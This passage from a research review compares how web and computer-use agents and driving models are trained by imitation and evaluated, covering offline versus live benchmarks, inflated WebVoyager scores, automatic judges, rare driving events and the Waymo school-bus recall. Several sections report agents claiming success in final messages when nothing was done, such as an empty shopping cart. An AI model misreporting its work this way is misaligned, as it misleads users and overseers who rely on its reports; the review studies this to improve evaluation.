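As on nuScenes, the score also doesn't measure whether the agent can recover from a mistake, because each step starts from the recorded page whatever the agent did before. An agent gets no credit if it would have noticed a wrong click and gone back, and a wrong click that would have made it fail the rest of the task counts as only one failed step.

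These problems affect task success and step accuracy differently. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes offline task success as a lower bound on true success. An agent that matches every recorded step would also complete the task on the real site, provided the site hasn't changed, and it may complete other tasks by routes that weren't recorded. Step accuracy isn't a lower bound on task success, because an agent that gets 17 of 18 steps right may still book the wrong flight.

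### The agent that did better on live websites

Sager and colleagues report that the success rate of SeeAct, a web agent, rose from 12% offline to 36% on live websites. Zheng and colleagues built SeeAct on GPT-4V, a model that could read screenshots. They tested it and three other systems both ways on 90 Mind2Web tasks. During the live tests, a person watched for harmful actions and judged whether each task was complete.

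| System | Offline, every step correct | Offline, one wrong step allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person locating the element it described | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

The survey's 12% matches the more lenient of SeeAct's two offline scores. By the usual rule, SeeAct completed only 3 of the 90 tasks offline (3%), compared with 34 on live websites (38%). The survey gives a slightly lower live figure of 36%.

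Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to tasks that have more than one workable plan. Recovery may have contributed too, since GPT-4V sometimes noticed earlier mistakes, such as a phone number in the wrong format. The totals don't show how much each factor contributed. Finding out would require checking, for each offline mismatch, whether the agent's action would have worked. The two sets of tasks also differed slightly, because the researchers updated dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked.

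FLAN-T5-XL is the most relevant system here because it learned from Mind2Web demonstrations by behavioural cloning. It completed 22 tasks offline when the researchers allowed one wrong step, but only 8 on live websites. After a wrong step offline, the next recorded page puts the agent back on the right route. A live website doesn't do this, so the lenient offline score is no longer a lower bound on live performance. Compounding error would produce this drop, although changes to the websites could also have hurt a model trained on older pages.

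FLAN-T5-XL had higher step accuracy than SeeAct, but SeeAct completed about four times as many live tasks, so step accuracy would have been a bad way to choose between them. On new tasks from familiar websites, FLAN-T5-XL matched 53.5% of steps and SeeAct 40.2%. FLAN-T5-XL also led on unfamiliar websites (41.1% against 32.4%) and in unfamiliar subject areas (38.9% against 36.8%). The two systems differed in size, inputs and training, so the comparison doesn't show that cloning caused the poor live results.

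### Why driving scores usually err the other way

The difference comes partly from how researchers measure a mismatch with the recording. In nuScenes, a planner receives a small distance error if it passes a parked car 20 centimetres further out than the human driver did. In Mind2Web, an agent that clicks a different but equally good button gets no credit for the step, and the whole task counts as failed.

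A driving planner can score well on the nuScenes recordings without any view of the road, but a web agent usually can't predict the next button to press from the last one. On live tasks, a web agent can often press "back" and try again after a mistake, whereas a driving mistake may be irreversible.

An exact-match test may be especially unfair to agents that explore. Xue and colleagues found that Operator, a web agent from OpenAI, took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference on tasks it completed. It often rechecked the requirements and corrected filters it had missed. A test that required Operator to repeat the human's steps exactly would count nearly all of these successes as failures.

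Offline scores can misrank both web agents and driving models. FLAN-T5-XL matched human steps better than SeeAct but was worse at completing live tasks. Similarly, Waymo's M0 copied human drivers more closely than M4 but drove worse.

### Accepting more than one action

Offline tests can accept more than one way of doing a task. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built AgentNetBench from recordings of people using desktop computers. It lists several correct actions for each step, so opening a menu and using a keyboard shortcut both count as correct if the test's creators accepted both.

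The researchers describe AgentNetBench as an efficient approximation of online tests, which take a lot of time and computing to set up and run. It is therefore useful during development, when a team may want to compare dozens of versions of one model. Its list of correct actions can still omit an unusual but valid one, and the agent still sees only states that a person reached.

How well a test on separate recorded states predicts online success should depend on how many steps the agent may take online. With a tight limit, the agent has little time to recover from mistakes, so its first choices matter most, but recovery matters more as the limit rises. Wang and colleagues report that their agents did better when given more steps, a benefit that such a test can't measure. Their largest model completed 45.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, an online test of desktop tasks, with a limit of 100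 steps.

OpenCUA's training data also suggests a way to test some recovery offline. The researchers let annotators make mistakes and used a model to identify the wrong steps. They left those steps out of the training targets and had the model write reasoning about how to correct them. An offline test could start from states just after a human mistake. This would test whether the agent can fix errors that people make, which may differ from its own.

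*WebCanvas* (2024) introduced Mind2Web-Live, which tests agents on live websites and checks their progress instead of their actions. Agents receive credit for reaching required intermediate states, such as a particular page, by any route. GPT-4 reached 48.8% of these states but completed only 23.1% of the tasks. Someone still has to choose the required states, and a website redesign can make them obsolete.

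### Live tests and inflated scores

Live tests solve the problem of alternative routes but have other problems. By early 2025, several developers were reporting success rates of 80% to 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. In April 2025, Xue and colleagues introduced Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and had at least two people judge each attempt.

| Agent | WebVoyager, as reported by its developers | Online-Mind2Web, judged by people |
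|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% |
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% |
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% |

Three other agents attempted the same Online-Mind2Web tasks. SeeAct, by then more than a year old, scored 30.7%. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use scored 29.0% with Claude 3.5 and 56.3% with Claude 3.7. With 300 tasks, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the test doesn't clearly separate Claude 3.7 from Operator.

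Exaggeration explains only part of the drop in scores from WebVoyager. A simple search agent could solve about half of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, and the new tasks were harder. Xue and colleagues also told agents not to use Google Search, to test how well the agents navigated the websites themselves.

Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, examined all 643 WebVoyager tasks and how developers had run them, and found 11 kinds of problem. About 15% of the tasks had answers that a language model might already know or could find with a simple search, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres. Other tasks were ambiguous. For example, an instruction to "book" a hotel might mean making a reservation or only choosing a suitable one.

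Developers had also changed the test in different ways. The team behind Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. Skyvern changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. People reviewed the Browser Use attempts that an automatic judge had marked as failed or unknown, but not those it had marked as successful, so mistakes that raised the score were left uncorrected.

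Akkil and colleagues then wrote a stricter version with 535 tasks. It specifies the website to use, gives explicit criteria for success and automatically sets dates relative to the day of the test. Two people judged each attempt and agreed 95.9% of the time. Operator scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original. Its results ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's website. The researchers had also replaced easy tasks with harder ones, so the difference of 18 percentage points reflects both stricter judging and a harder test.

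### Websites that change

A live test can become invalid when the websites it uses change. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were no longer possible or had outdated reference routes. The old recordings still give repeatable offline scores, but those scores partly measure performance on outdated versions of websites.

More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contained fixed dates, many of which have now passed. Researchers usually replace these with future dates, but the choice of date affects the difficulty, because an agent that has to click through a calendar month by month needs more actions to reach a date eight months away than one next week.

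Websites can also vary by location. A sports website may show different menus in different countries, and European visitors may first have to deal with a cookie notice. Some websites now interrupt suspected bots with a CAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. Some agent developers count this as a failure, while others don't report how they treat it. Akkil and colleagues let a person complete the CAPTCHA and allow another attempt after an outage, but not after an agent's mistake.

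These differences make it hard to attribute a change in score to a change in training. If a developer tests a cloned agent in March and a retrained one in September, the websites may have changed as much as the agent. Running both agents in the same week from the same location would remove much of this uncertainty.

### Automatic judges

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. Xue and colleagues compared several of these automatic judges with people. WebVoyager's method, using GPT-4o, agreed with people 73.9% of the time. A common reason for disagreement was that the judge accepted a false claim in the agent's final message.

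The researchers' own judge, WebJudge, lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and then decides whether the agent succeeded, without using the agent's final message. With o4-mini, its decisions matched human ones 85.7% of the time, and its success rates differed from human ones by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The second figure looks better because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a total. A judge can therefore estimate an agent's overall success rate well but still be unreliable on individual attempts, which matters if developers use its decisions to select training data.

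An agent's measured success rate can also depend on the judge. Browser Use had a success rate of 30.0% according to human evaluators, 40.1% according to WebJudge with GPT-4o, and 26.0% according to WebJudge with o4-mini. A developer who changed judges between two versions of an agent could mistake the effect of the new judge for progress.

Using several judges may help. In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) test a phone agent on real Android devices and average the scores that several vision-language models give each attempt. For reinforcement learning, they keep only attempts that all the judges rate as successful. Averaging reduces random errors, but it won't help much if the same false claim leads all the judges to the same error.

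Scoring by fixed rules can also be inaccurate. Xue and colleagues cite tests on WebArena's simulated websites in which people judged that an agent using Claude 3.7 had completed 55.1% of tasks, compared with only 30.8% under the benchmark's rules.

### Websites that developers can reset

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by running their own copies of websites. The agent still has to deal with the results of its actions, but the pages don't change between tests, and the software can check directly what the agent did.

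In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten such websites with 1,800 tasks. Each task has exactly one correct target, such as the only bag that meets every condition in a shopping request. The program records each meaningful change, including searches, filters, opened items and final actions, so a test can accept any route to the target without using a language model to judge the result.

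The scores were much higher than those from early 2025. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 85.3% of tasks, and one using GPT-5.4 completed 82.7%. Three smaller agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 34% and 37%. The tasks and websites differ from those in Online-Mind2Web, so these figures don't measure how much the stronger agents have improved on live websites, but they do make the 2025 results a poor guide to current agents.

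Chung and colleagues also measured where agents failed. The Claude agent found the correct item in 91.0% of tasks and completed the final action in 93.7% of those. UI-TARS, one of the smaller agents, found the correct item in 49.2% of tasks and completed the final action in 73.9% of those. The researchers also compared successful and failed attempts that had reached the same state, and found that the first wrong step was most often opening the wrong item's page. An agent trained on demonstrations that go straight to the right item would have few examples of what to do after opening the wrong one.

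A database can also expose false claims of success. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), an October report on a computer-use agent, tested several models on WebVoyager-Static, an offline version of WebVoyager. The five models with published live scores scored 12.8 to 33.1 percentage points lower on the offline version. In some runs that appeared successful, the database had recorded no change, meaning a shopping cart was still empty or a booking had not gone through. The report suggests that judging from screenshots alone may reward agents for giving persuasive answers too early. Differences between the live and offline websites may also explain part of the gap.

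These ten copied websites are less varied than the live web and can't include all of its pop-ups, unusual menus and outages. An agent trained on similar copies might also learn their particular layouts.

### Matching the test to the claim

The most suitable test depends on what a developer wants to claim about an agent.

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts a person's next action more accurately than before | Recorded steps with one correct action |
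| The agent chooses a workable action in states that people reach | Recorded steps with several correct actions |
| The agent recovers from its own mistakes, or a change in training improved its results | Repeated attempts on websites that reset to the same state |
| The agent can do ordinary tasks on today's web | Live websites, with human judges and a record of the date, location and excluded tasks |

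For agents trained on offline data, Sager and colleagues recommend reporting step accuracy and, where possible, success on live websites. They also recommend requiring the agent to signal that it has finished. Otherwise a test can't show whether the agent would have stopped or kept clicking after completing the task.

A gap between the two scores doesn't establish covariate shift, because the websites, the scoring rule and the judge may also have changed. For a more direct test, a researcher could use a website that can be reset, let the student work until it leaves the expert's usual route, save that state, and have both the student and the expert continue from it. If the expert usually succeeds from there and the student doesn't, the student lacks a recovery skill that the expert could teach. If both fail, the mistake may be impossible to undo, or the expert may not know how to recover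 either.

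## Rare situations missing from driving logs and agent demonstrations

Even a well-designed test covers only the situations its developers thought to include. Training data has a similar limit, and the few unusual examples it does contain have little influence on a student trained by behavioural cloning.

### Why the average loss neglects rare events

Cloning minimises the average loss over all recorded samples. If an event makes up a share $p$ of them, the average is

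$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{common}} + p\,L_{\text{rare}}$$

An event that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 samples, such as an animal running into the road, appears 10 times in a million samples. If the student's loss is 0.1 on ordinary samples and 5 on these ten, the ten add only 0.00005 to the average loss, or 0.05% of the total. Learning to handle the animal perfectly would lower the average by no more than that, while reducing the loss on ordinary samples by 0.1% would lower it by twice as much.

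If an event appears in one of every 100,000 samples, ten million samples would include about 100 examples of it, but enlarging the dataset would not change the event's share of the loss. The extra examples may still help, because a large enough network can learn both common and rare cases. However, the number of samples can exaggerate their variety, since a camera that records ten images per second gets ten samples of the same animal in one second. Giving those samples more weight would increase their share of the loss, but the network might then memorise that animal.

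A situation can also be missing because experts avoid it. Careful drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the road, and a strong coding agent seldom spends 29 turns reading the wrong files. Yang and colleagues note that recovery behaviours are scarce in driving data partly for this reason. More recordings of the same expert add few examples of such situations, so developers need altered recordings or data from states the student model reached.

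Other situations did not exist when the developers collected the data. A city may introduce a new kind of road sign, or a software library may change its commands. No number of older recordings can include these changes, and the model can't encounter them by practicing in the old environment. The developers have to collect new data or rely on what the model learned elsewhere, such as in pretraining.

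### When more driving data made results worse

Codevilla and colleagues tested whether more demonstrations would improve a cloned driver. They collected over 400 hours of driving by a scripted expert in one simulated town, and had 100 hours left after removing simulation failures, duplicates and "edge cases". They trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours, with four training runs for each amount.

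The models trained on 10 hours of data did best in most tests, particularly in dense traffic and in unfamiliar weather or an unfamiliar town. The researchers attribute this to larger datasets adding common behaviours faster than variety, which made the models overfit to repetitive driving. The inertia problem described earlier also became more common with more data.

The town had only 2.9 kilometres of drivable road. At the expert's normal speed of 35 kilometres per hour, a car could cover that distance in five minutes, or as many as 1,200 times in 100 hours. The expert never changed lanes or overtook, so no dataset contained examples of those manoeuvres. Even in ordinary traffic, the models reacted better to vehicles whose type and colour were more common in the simulator.

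The average-loss argument could explain why results stopped improving, but not why they got worse, because rare events that keep the same share of a growing dataset also keep the same influence on the loss. Overfitting to the same streets and vehicles is a plausible reason for the decline, but the researchers didn't test it by adding the same number of hours from different towns. Results also varied considerably between random seeds, especially in dense traffic.

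We therefore cannot conclude that 10 hours is enough for a driving system. In Waymo's scaling experiments on real driving, described earlier, closed-loop failures fell as training compute increased. Real roads supply more variety than one small simulated town, but even a very large dataset may contain few examples of a particular rare event.

### A dataset built from rare scenes

Developers can increase the share of rare events by searching existing recordings for them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this for its Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving. The dataset contains 4,021 20-second segments with views from eight cameras.

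The researchers used rules and multimodal language models to search for scenes in 11 categories, including construction sites, objects on the road and vehicles that cut in. A scene might show a cyclist losing control, a flooded road or a pedestrian directing traffic. In one set of recordings covering 6.39 million miles, the automated search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original driving, an average of about 3 miles per category in every 100,000 miles driven.

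The search rules depend on labels from Waymo's perception and prediction software, so they could miss events that the software mislabelled or that nobody had thought to look for. To widen the search, the researchers also had Google's Gemini model look for unusual objects. They then had a Gemini model rate how rare the scenes in several datasets were, and theirs got the highest ratings. That comparison is weaker evidence than the mileage figures because Gemini had also helped select some of their scenes.

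Distance from the recorded path is a poor way to score such scenes, because a driver may have several good options. NAVSIM's rules also have problems, because they require the positions of other road users, which are hard to define for a flock of birds, and penalise leaving the road even when that is the safest way to avoid a crash.

Xu and colleagues therefore asked trained raters to score three possible paths for each scene. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a safety, legal or reaction-time fault, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. The planner's path earns a score by matching one of the rated paths. Let $s$ be the rating of that path, $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ the planner's sideways and lengthways distances from it, and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ and $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ the distances allowed. The score is

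$$s \times 0.1^{\max(r-1,\,0)}, \qquad r = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

At speeds above 11 metres per second, a plan can be up to 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways from a path after three seconds and still earn that path's full score. If the path is worth 10 points, a plan 1.2 metres to one side scores about 6.3. The benchmark uses the best match among the three paths and averages the scores at three and five seconds, with a minimum result of 4.

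In a test on similar rare scenes, a model based on Gemini scored 7.14 before training on the new dataset and 7.22 afterwards. Adding more camera views raised the score to 7.30, and sampling several plans raised it to 7.39. The gain from training on rare scenes was small, at least for this model and measure.

In late 2025, a planner called Poutine had the best score, 7.986, among the published methods that Xu and colleagues compared. A much simpler network without a language model scored 7.543. Poutine had an advantage because its developers used the raters' score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Another planner, AutoVLA, whose reward was based on distance error, scored 7.556. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, also finds varied results among planners that use language models.

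Across 19 submissions, distance error only roughly predicted the raters' scores. A planner called WayNet had one of the lowest distance errors, but the raters scored it well below most of the others.

Even on a dataset of rare scenes, an average score can hide serious failures. A planner would score about 7.99 overall if it averaged 8.43 on 90% of scenes and received the minimum score of 4 on the rest. The test is also open-loop, so it doesn't measure whether a planner can recover from its own mistakes.

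### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arms extended. Cars meet stopped school buses on relatively few journeys, but that alone doesn't show that a shortage of training examples was to blame.

Waymo gave a different explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo said the cars had stopped or were stopping for the buses but then moved off too early. Its software had a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the system sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus and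 commanded it to proceed.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles so that waiting for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way.

The report doesn't identify imitation learning or missing examples as the cause. The cars had begun to respond correctly to the buses, and the improper passing appeared only after a change to an existing system. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* also quotes Waymo as saying that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters each week. An event unusual on one journey can therefore be common across a fleet.

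In a later incident, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car's system prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals, and the worker wrongly answered "No". The car then passed while the bus's stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which had not yet determined the probable cause.

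In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA stated in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the November 2025 update. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months before the update was complete, and nearly a year passed between the update and the new inquiry, so this majority doesn't mean that incidents became more frequent. NHTSA will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

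### How success filters remove difficult tasks

Developers of language agents can create gaps in the data when they choose which demonstrations to keep. They often have an expert attempt many tasks, then train the student only on the successful attempts. This removes many bad examples, but it leaves the student with a much easier set of tasks than the expert attempted.

Suppose an expert attempts each task once. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ tasks and the expert succeeds on a fraction $p_k$ of them, the group's share of the remaining demonstrations is

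$$q_k = \frac{n_k p_k}{\sum_j n_j p_j}$$

The effect is large in the software-repair experiments by Lauffer and colleagues. They used two groups of tasks to produce attempts that a student began and an expert finished. The figures below are calculated from their success rates, before any other filtering.

| | First group | Harder group |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 2,308 | 2,476 |
| Success rate | 62.3% | 12% |
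| Successful attempts | About 1,440 | About 300 |
| Share of all tasks attempted | 48% | 52% |
| Share of successful attempts | 83% | 17% |

The harder group made up just over half of the tasks but only about a sixth of the successful attempts. Earlier filtering partly explains the difference in difficulty. The researchers had taken the easier group from tasks with published expert demonstrations, so they already knew that a language model could solve those tasks.

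More attempts could restore some of the missing tasks. If each attempt at a task has an independent 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 47% in five attempts and 72% in ten. But a group of tasks with an average success rate of 12% may include many that the expert can never solve. Extra attempts also add more demonstrations of the easy tasks unless the developer limits how many to keep. Lauffer and colleagues avoided reusing tasks the student had already trained on because they found that too many demonstrations of one task hurt performance.

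Unlike rare driving events, tasks missing from agent demonstrations may be common in practice. A difficult repair may come up often in real software work but be rare in the training data because the expert usually fails at it.

### Learning from unsuccessful attempts

Training only on successful demonstrations may discard useful behaviour in the failed ones. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, studied this in WebShop, where their expert, GPT-4, solved only about 35% of the training tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student on GPT-4's successes, let it try the tasks, and added its own successes to the data. The student still had not solved about half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed.

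The student often chose an unsuitable product from the first page instead of looking at the next one. GPT-4 sometimes looked at the next page but then failed for another reason, so the filter removed its useful action along with the mistake. In another example, GPT-3.5 opened the page for a table lamp when the customer wanted a wall lamp, then went back to search again. The student could complete that task from the beginning but couldn't recover if it started on the wrong product page.

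Lan and colleagues recovered useful parts of such attempts as follows:

1. They trained the student on the expert's successful attempts.
2. They let the student try each task from the beginning and from up to five evenly spaced points in the expert's attempt, whether or not that attempt had succeeded.
3. If the student succeeded only from a later point, they kept the expert's actions leading there and the student's successful finish.
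4. If the student succeeded from one point but failed from the next, they treated the expert's actions in between as harmful. They then looked for a successful recovery and trained the student only on the actions after the harm.
5. They retrained the student and repeated the process.

The table shows the share of test tasks completed in two WebShop experiments and in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation with tasks of about 20 steps.

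| Training data | WebShop, 11,338 expert attempts | WebShop, 2,835 expert attempts | ScienceWorld, 2,120 expert attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All expert attempts | 37.2% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| Successful expert attempts | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| Expert successes plus the student's successes | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| Useful parts of failures as well | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |

Training on every failure did no better than training on successes alone, and in two of the three experiments it did much worse. Selecting the useful parts of the failures improved results in all three. The last two methods gave the student the same number of tries per task, so extra practice alone doesn't explain the gain.

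Adding attempts from GPT-3.5, a weaker and cheaper expert, raised the results further to 62.0% and 50.0% in the two WebShop experiments. But this version also gave the student 11 tries per task instead of 6, so the extra tries may account for some of the improvement.

The method works only if developers can restart the environment from the middle of an attempt. They can often do this with a copied website or software project, but rarely with a live shop.

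In their 2026 hardware-testing study, described earlier, Zhang and colleagues also kept failures and paired them with successful repairs. For each hardware design, they generated several test programs, prioritized the one that exercised the least of the design, and kept the revision that improved it most. With the same number of simulator runs and training examples, starting from the least thorough program worked better than starting from the best, a middle or a randomly chosen one.

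The agent seems to have learned to repair its work. After training only on the expert's work, its first drafts passed 45.5% of tests, and three revisions added about 15 percentage points. After further training on repairs, its first drafts improved only to 48.2%, but revising them added 21 points.

This approach is easier when a simulator can score every revision. It is harder in software repair, where a useful edit may not make any more tests pass until several other edits are in place. TakeAD, a related driving method from Yang and colleagues, treats expert takeovers as signs of failure and trains a planner on comparisons built from those moments.

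### Tests on unfamiliar codebases and websites

Zhang and colleagues found the improvement on unfamiliar hardware projects. They used 83 projects for the main test and removed from the training data any project with a file that closely resembled one of them. On another 156 tasks, also checked for overlap with the training data, the pass rate rose from 48.3% before training to 85.0% after.

These results show that the training also helped with designs that weren't in the data. But the agent still used a familiar kind of simulator for the same kind of task. The researchers also didn't compare these results with performance on designs from the training set, so we can't tell how much unfamiliarity hurt the agent.

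In the Mind2Web step scores given earlier, FLAN-T5-XL, which was trained on demonstrations, scored 12.4 percentage points lower on unfamiliar websites than on familiar ones. SeeAct was not trained on those demonstrations, but its score also fell, by 7.8 points. The comparison is rough, but some of FLAN-T5-XL's drop may have occurred because the unfamiliar websites were harder, rather than because examples were missing.

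The difference was larger in unfamiliar subject areas, where FLAN-T5-XL scored 14.6 points lower than on familiar websites and SeeAct scored 3.4 points lower. This is consistent with FLAN-T5-XL relying on patterns specific to its demonstrations, although other differences between the systems may also have contributed.

Neither the hardware tests nor the Mind2Web scores measure how agents respond to something that didn't exist during training. A developer could test this by comparing an agent's performance on a tool released after its last training data was collected with its performance on an older tool that does the same job.

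## Whether broad pretraining protects a fine-tuned policy

ALVINN was trained from scratch on a few minutes of driving. Language agents and many recent driving models instead start from a network already trained on a very wide range of text or images. The hope that this pretraining protects them from the failures of cloning rests on two separate claims.

One claim is that pretraining supplies knowledge of rare situations. A driving log may contain no flooded roads, but the internet has plenty of pictures and descriptions of them. To support this claim, an experiment would have to show that a policy handles situations missing from its demonstrations better with pretraining than without it.

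The other claim is that pretraining gives a network features that make it less likely to rely on spurious cues. A feature is something the network computes from its input, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead. A network that starts from random weights can learn to detect a brake light on the dashboard more easily than a pedestrian, because the light always looks the same and is always in the same place. A pretrained network may already recognise pedestrians, which would make it less likely to rely on the light. Testing this requires training two policies on the same demonstrations, one with pretraining and one without, and then changing the cue. If the claim is right, the pretrained policy's driving will worsen less.

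Comparisons between a pretrained network and the same network trained from scratch are rare in driving. Yang and colleagues note that developers who use a large pretrained network typically only adapt it.

### ImageNet and the luck of the random seed

Codevilla and colleagues made one of the few comparisons of policies with and without pretraining. They trained their driving policy 12 times with different random seeds, then repeated this with image-processing layers pretrained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The table shows how much the success rate varied between runs.

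| Traffic | Variation without ImageNet | Variation with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 4% |
| Regular | 26% | 12% |
| Dense | 42% | 38% |

Pretraining made the results much more consistent on empty roads. It helped least in dense traffic, where the car had to react to other road users and the results were barely more consistent. This holds however the paper's figures are read, but their scale is unclear, because the paper labels them as variances and also says that the success rate can change by up to 42%. If they are variances in squared percentage points, the standard deviation fell from 4.8 to 2.0 points on empty roads and from 6.5 to 6.2 in dense traffic.

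Part of the improvement may arise because pretraining on ImageNet gives all 12 runs the same starting weights in the image-processing layers. This would make the runs more alike even if those weights were useless for driving. Starting every run from one shared set of random weights would show how much this matters.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee good driving. The two models described earlier were both pretrained on ImageNet, yet one tended to hit the vehicle ahead and the other stopped for no reason. Codevilla and colleagues still saw the inertia problem in their main model, which was also pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet pretraining teaches a network to name objects in photographs, which gives it little information about when a stationary car should move off.

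### Driving models built on vision-language models

A vision-language model is trained on images together with text, so it might be better at interpreting what a scene means for a driver. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) tested two general-purpose models, without training them to drive, on the rare scenes in Waymo's long-tail dataset, which uses human raters' judgements to produce a score between 4 and 10.

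| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| General model, 7 billion parameters | 5.40 |
| General model, 3 billion parameters | 5.59 |
| The smaller model after 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan | 7.74 |
| The same, plus 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes | 8.12 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 8.13 |

Recognizing a construction site was clearly not enough to plan a path through one. The third row supports the first claim better. That model's driving data covered only ordinary driving in Japan, where traffic keeps left, yet it did nearly as well on rare American scenes as the version trained on such scenes. But none of the versions started from random weights, so the experiment can't show how much of this transfer came from general pretraining and how much from the Japanese driving data. The test is also open-loop.

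*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving policy built on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had trained to answer questions about the physical world. NVIDIA's driving data covered 80,000 hours in 25 countries. The company then fine-tuned the model on 700,000 video segments with written explanations linking each decision to its cause, such as slowing because the vehicle ahead had stopped.

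The model predicted six paths for each scene in a set of difficult cases. Over six seconds, the best of the six was on average 0.994 metres from the human's path for a version trained to output only paths, and 0.868 metres for a version that also wrote explanations. In closed-loop simulation of 75 difficult scenarios, the version that wrote explanations left the road in 11% of scenarios, compared with 17% for the paths-only version, and had a close encounter in 3%, compared with 4%.

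The second of those differences amounts to about one scenario, and each figure has a reported uncertainty of 2 to 3 percentage points. The simulation also replays the recorded traffic and excludes any event after the car has moved more than 4 metres from the recorded path. This exclusion avoids penalising the car for badly rendered images, but it removes the largest deviations, where covariate shift should do the most harm.

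Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the results measure the benefit of written explanations rather than of pretraining. NVIDIA supports its choice of pretrained model with a test of questions about driving scenes, on which Cosmos-Reason scored 66.2% and the best general model 62.2%. A later benchmark found that answering questions well does not guarantee good driving.

Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, came closer to isolating the effect of language. They connected the same planner to two image-processing networks, one from a vision-language model adapted to driving and one trained on images alone. The planner scored 90.80 on NAVSIM with the vision-language network and 88.88 with the image-only network.

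The two versions differed more on individual scenes than on average. In 279 scenes, one version did very well and the other very badly. The vision-language version won 139 of the 187 complex scenes in this group, including all 12 with hidden or densely packed road users. The image-only version won 55 of the 92 scenes that required only simple lane keeping. This fits the idea that broad knowledge helps most in unusual situations. However, a separate count that required wins to be more stable split the large differences almost evenly, 159 to 153. Both networks were pretrained, and the vision-language one had extra training on driving, so the experiment compares two kinds of preparation.

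### Unfamiliar obstacles in closed loop

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested the first claim more severely in *Fail2Drive*. They built 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something the models had not seen in training, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. A rule-based driver with full information completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them could be completed.

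| Model | Language model inside | Input | Familiar routes completed | Changed routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Yes | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Orion | Yes | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| TransFuser++ | No | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | No | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| PlanT 2.0 | No | Exact object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% |

SimLingo and TransFuser++ did equally well on familiar routes, but SimLingo's performance dropped more when the scenes changed. Orion's dropped least, though it started from a much lower level. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that broad pretraining doesn't necessarily help a policy generalise. Their comparison doesn't rule out a benefit, because the models also differ in sensors, design and training data, and SimLingo might have done even worse without the pretraining.

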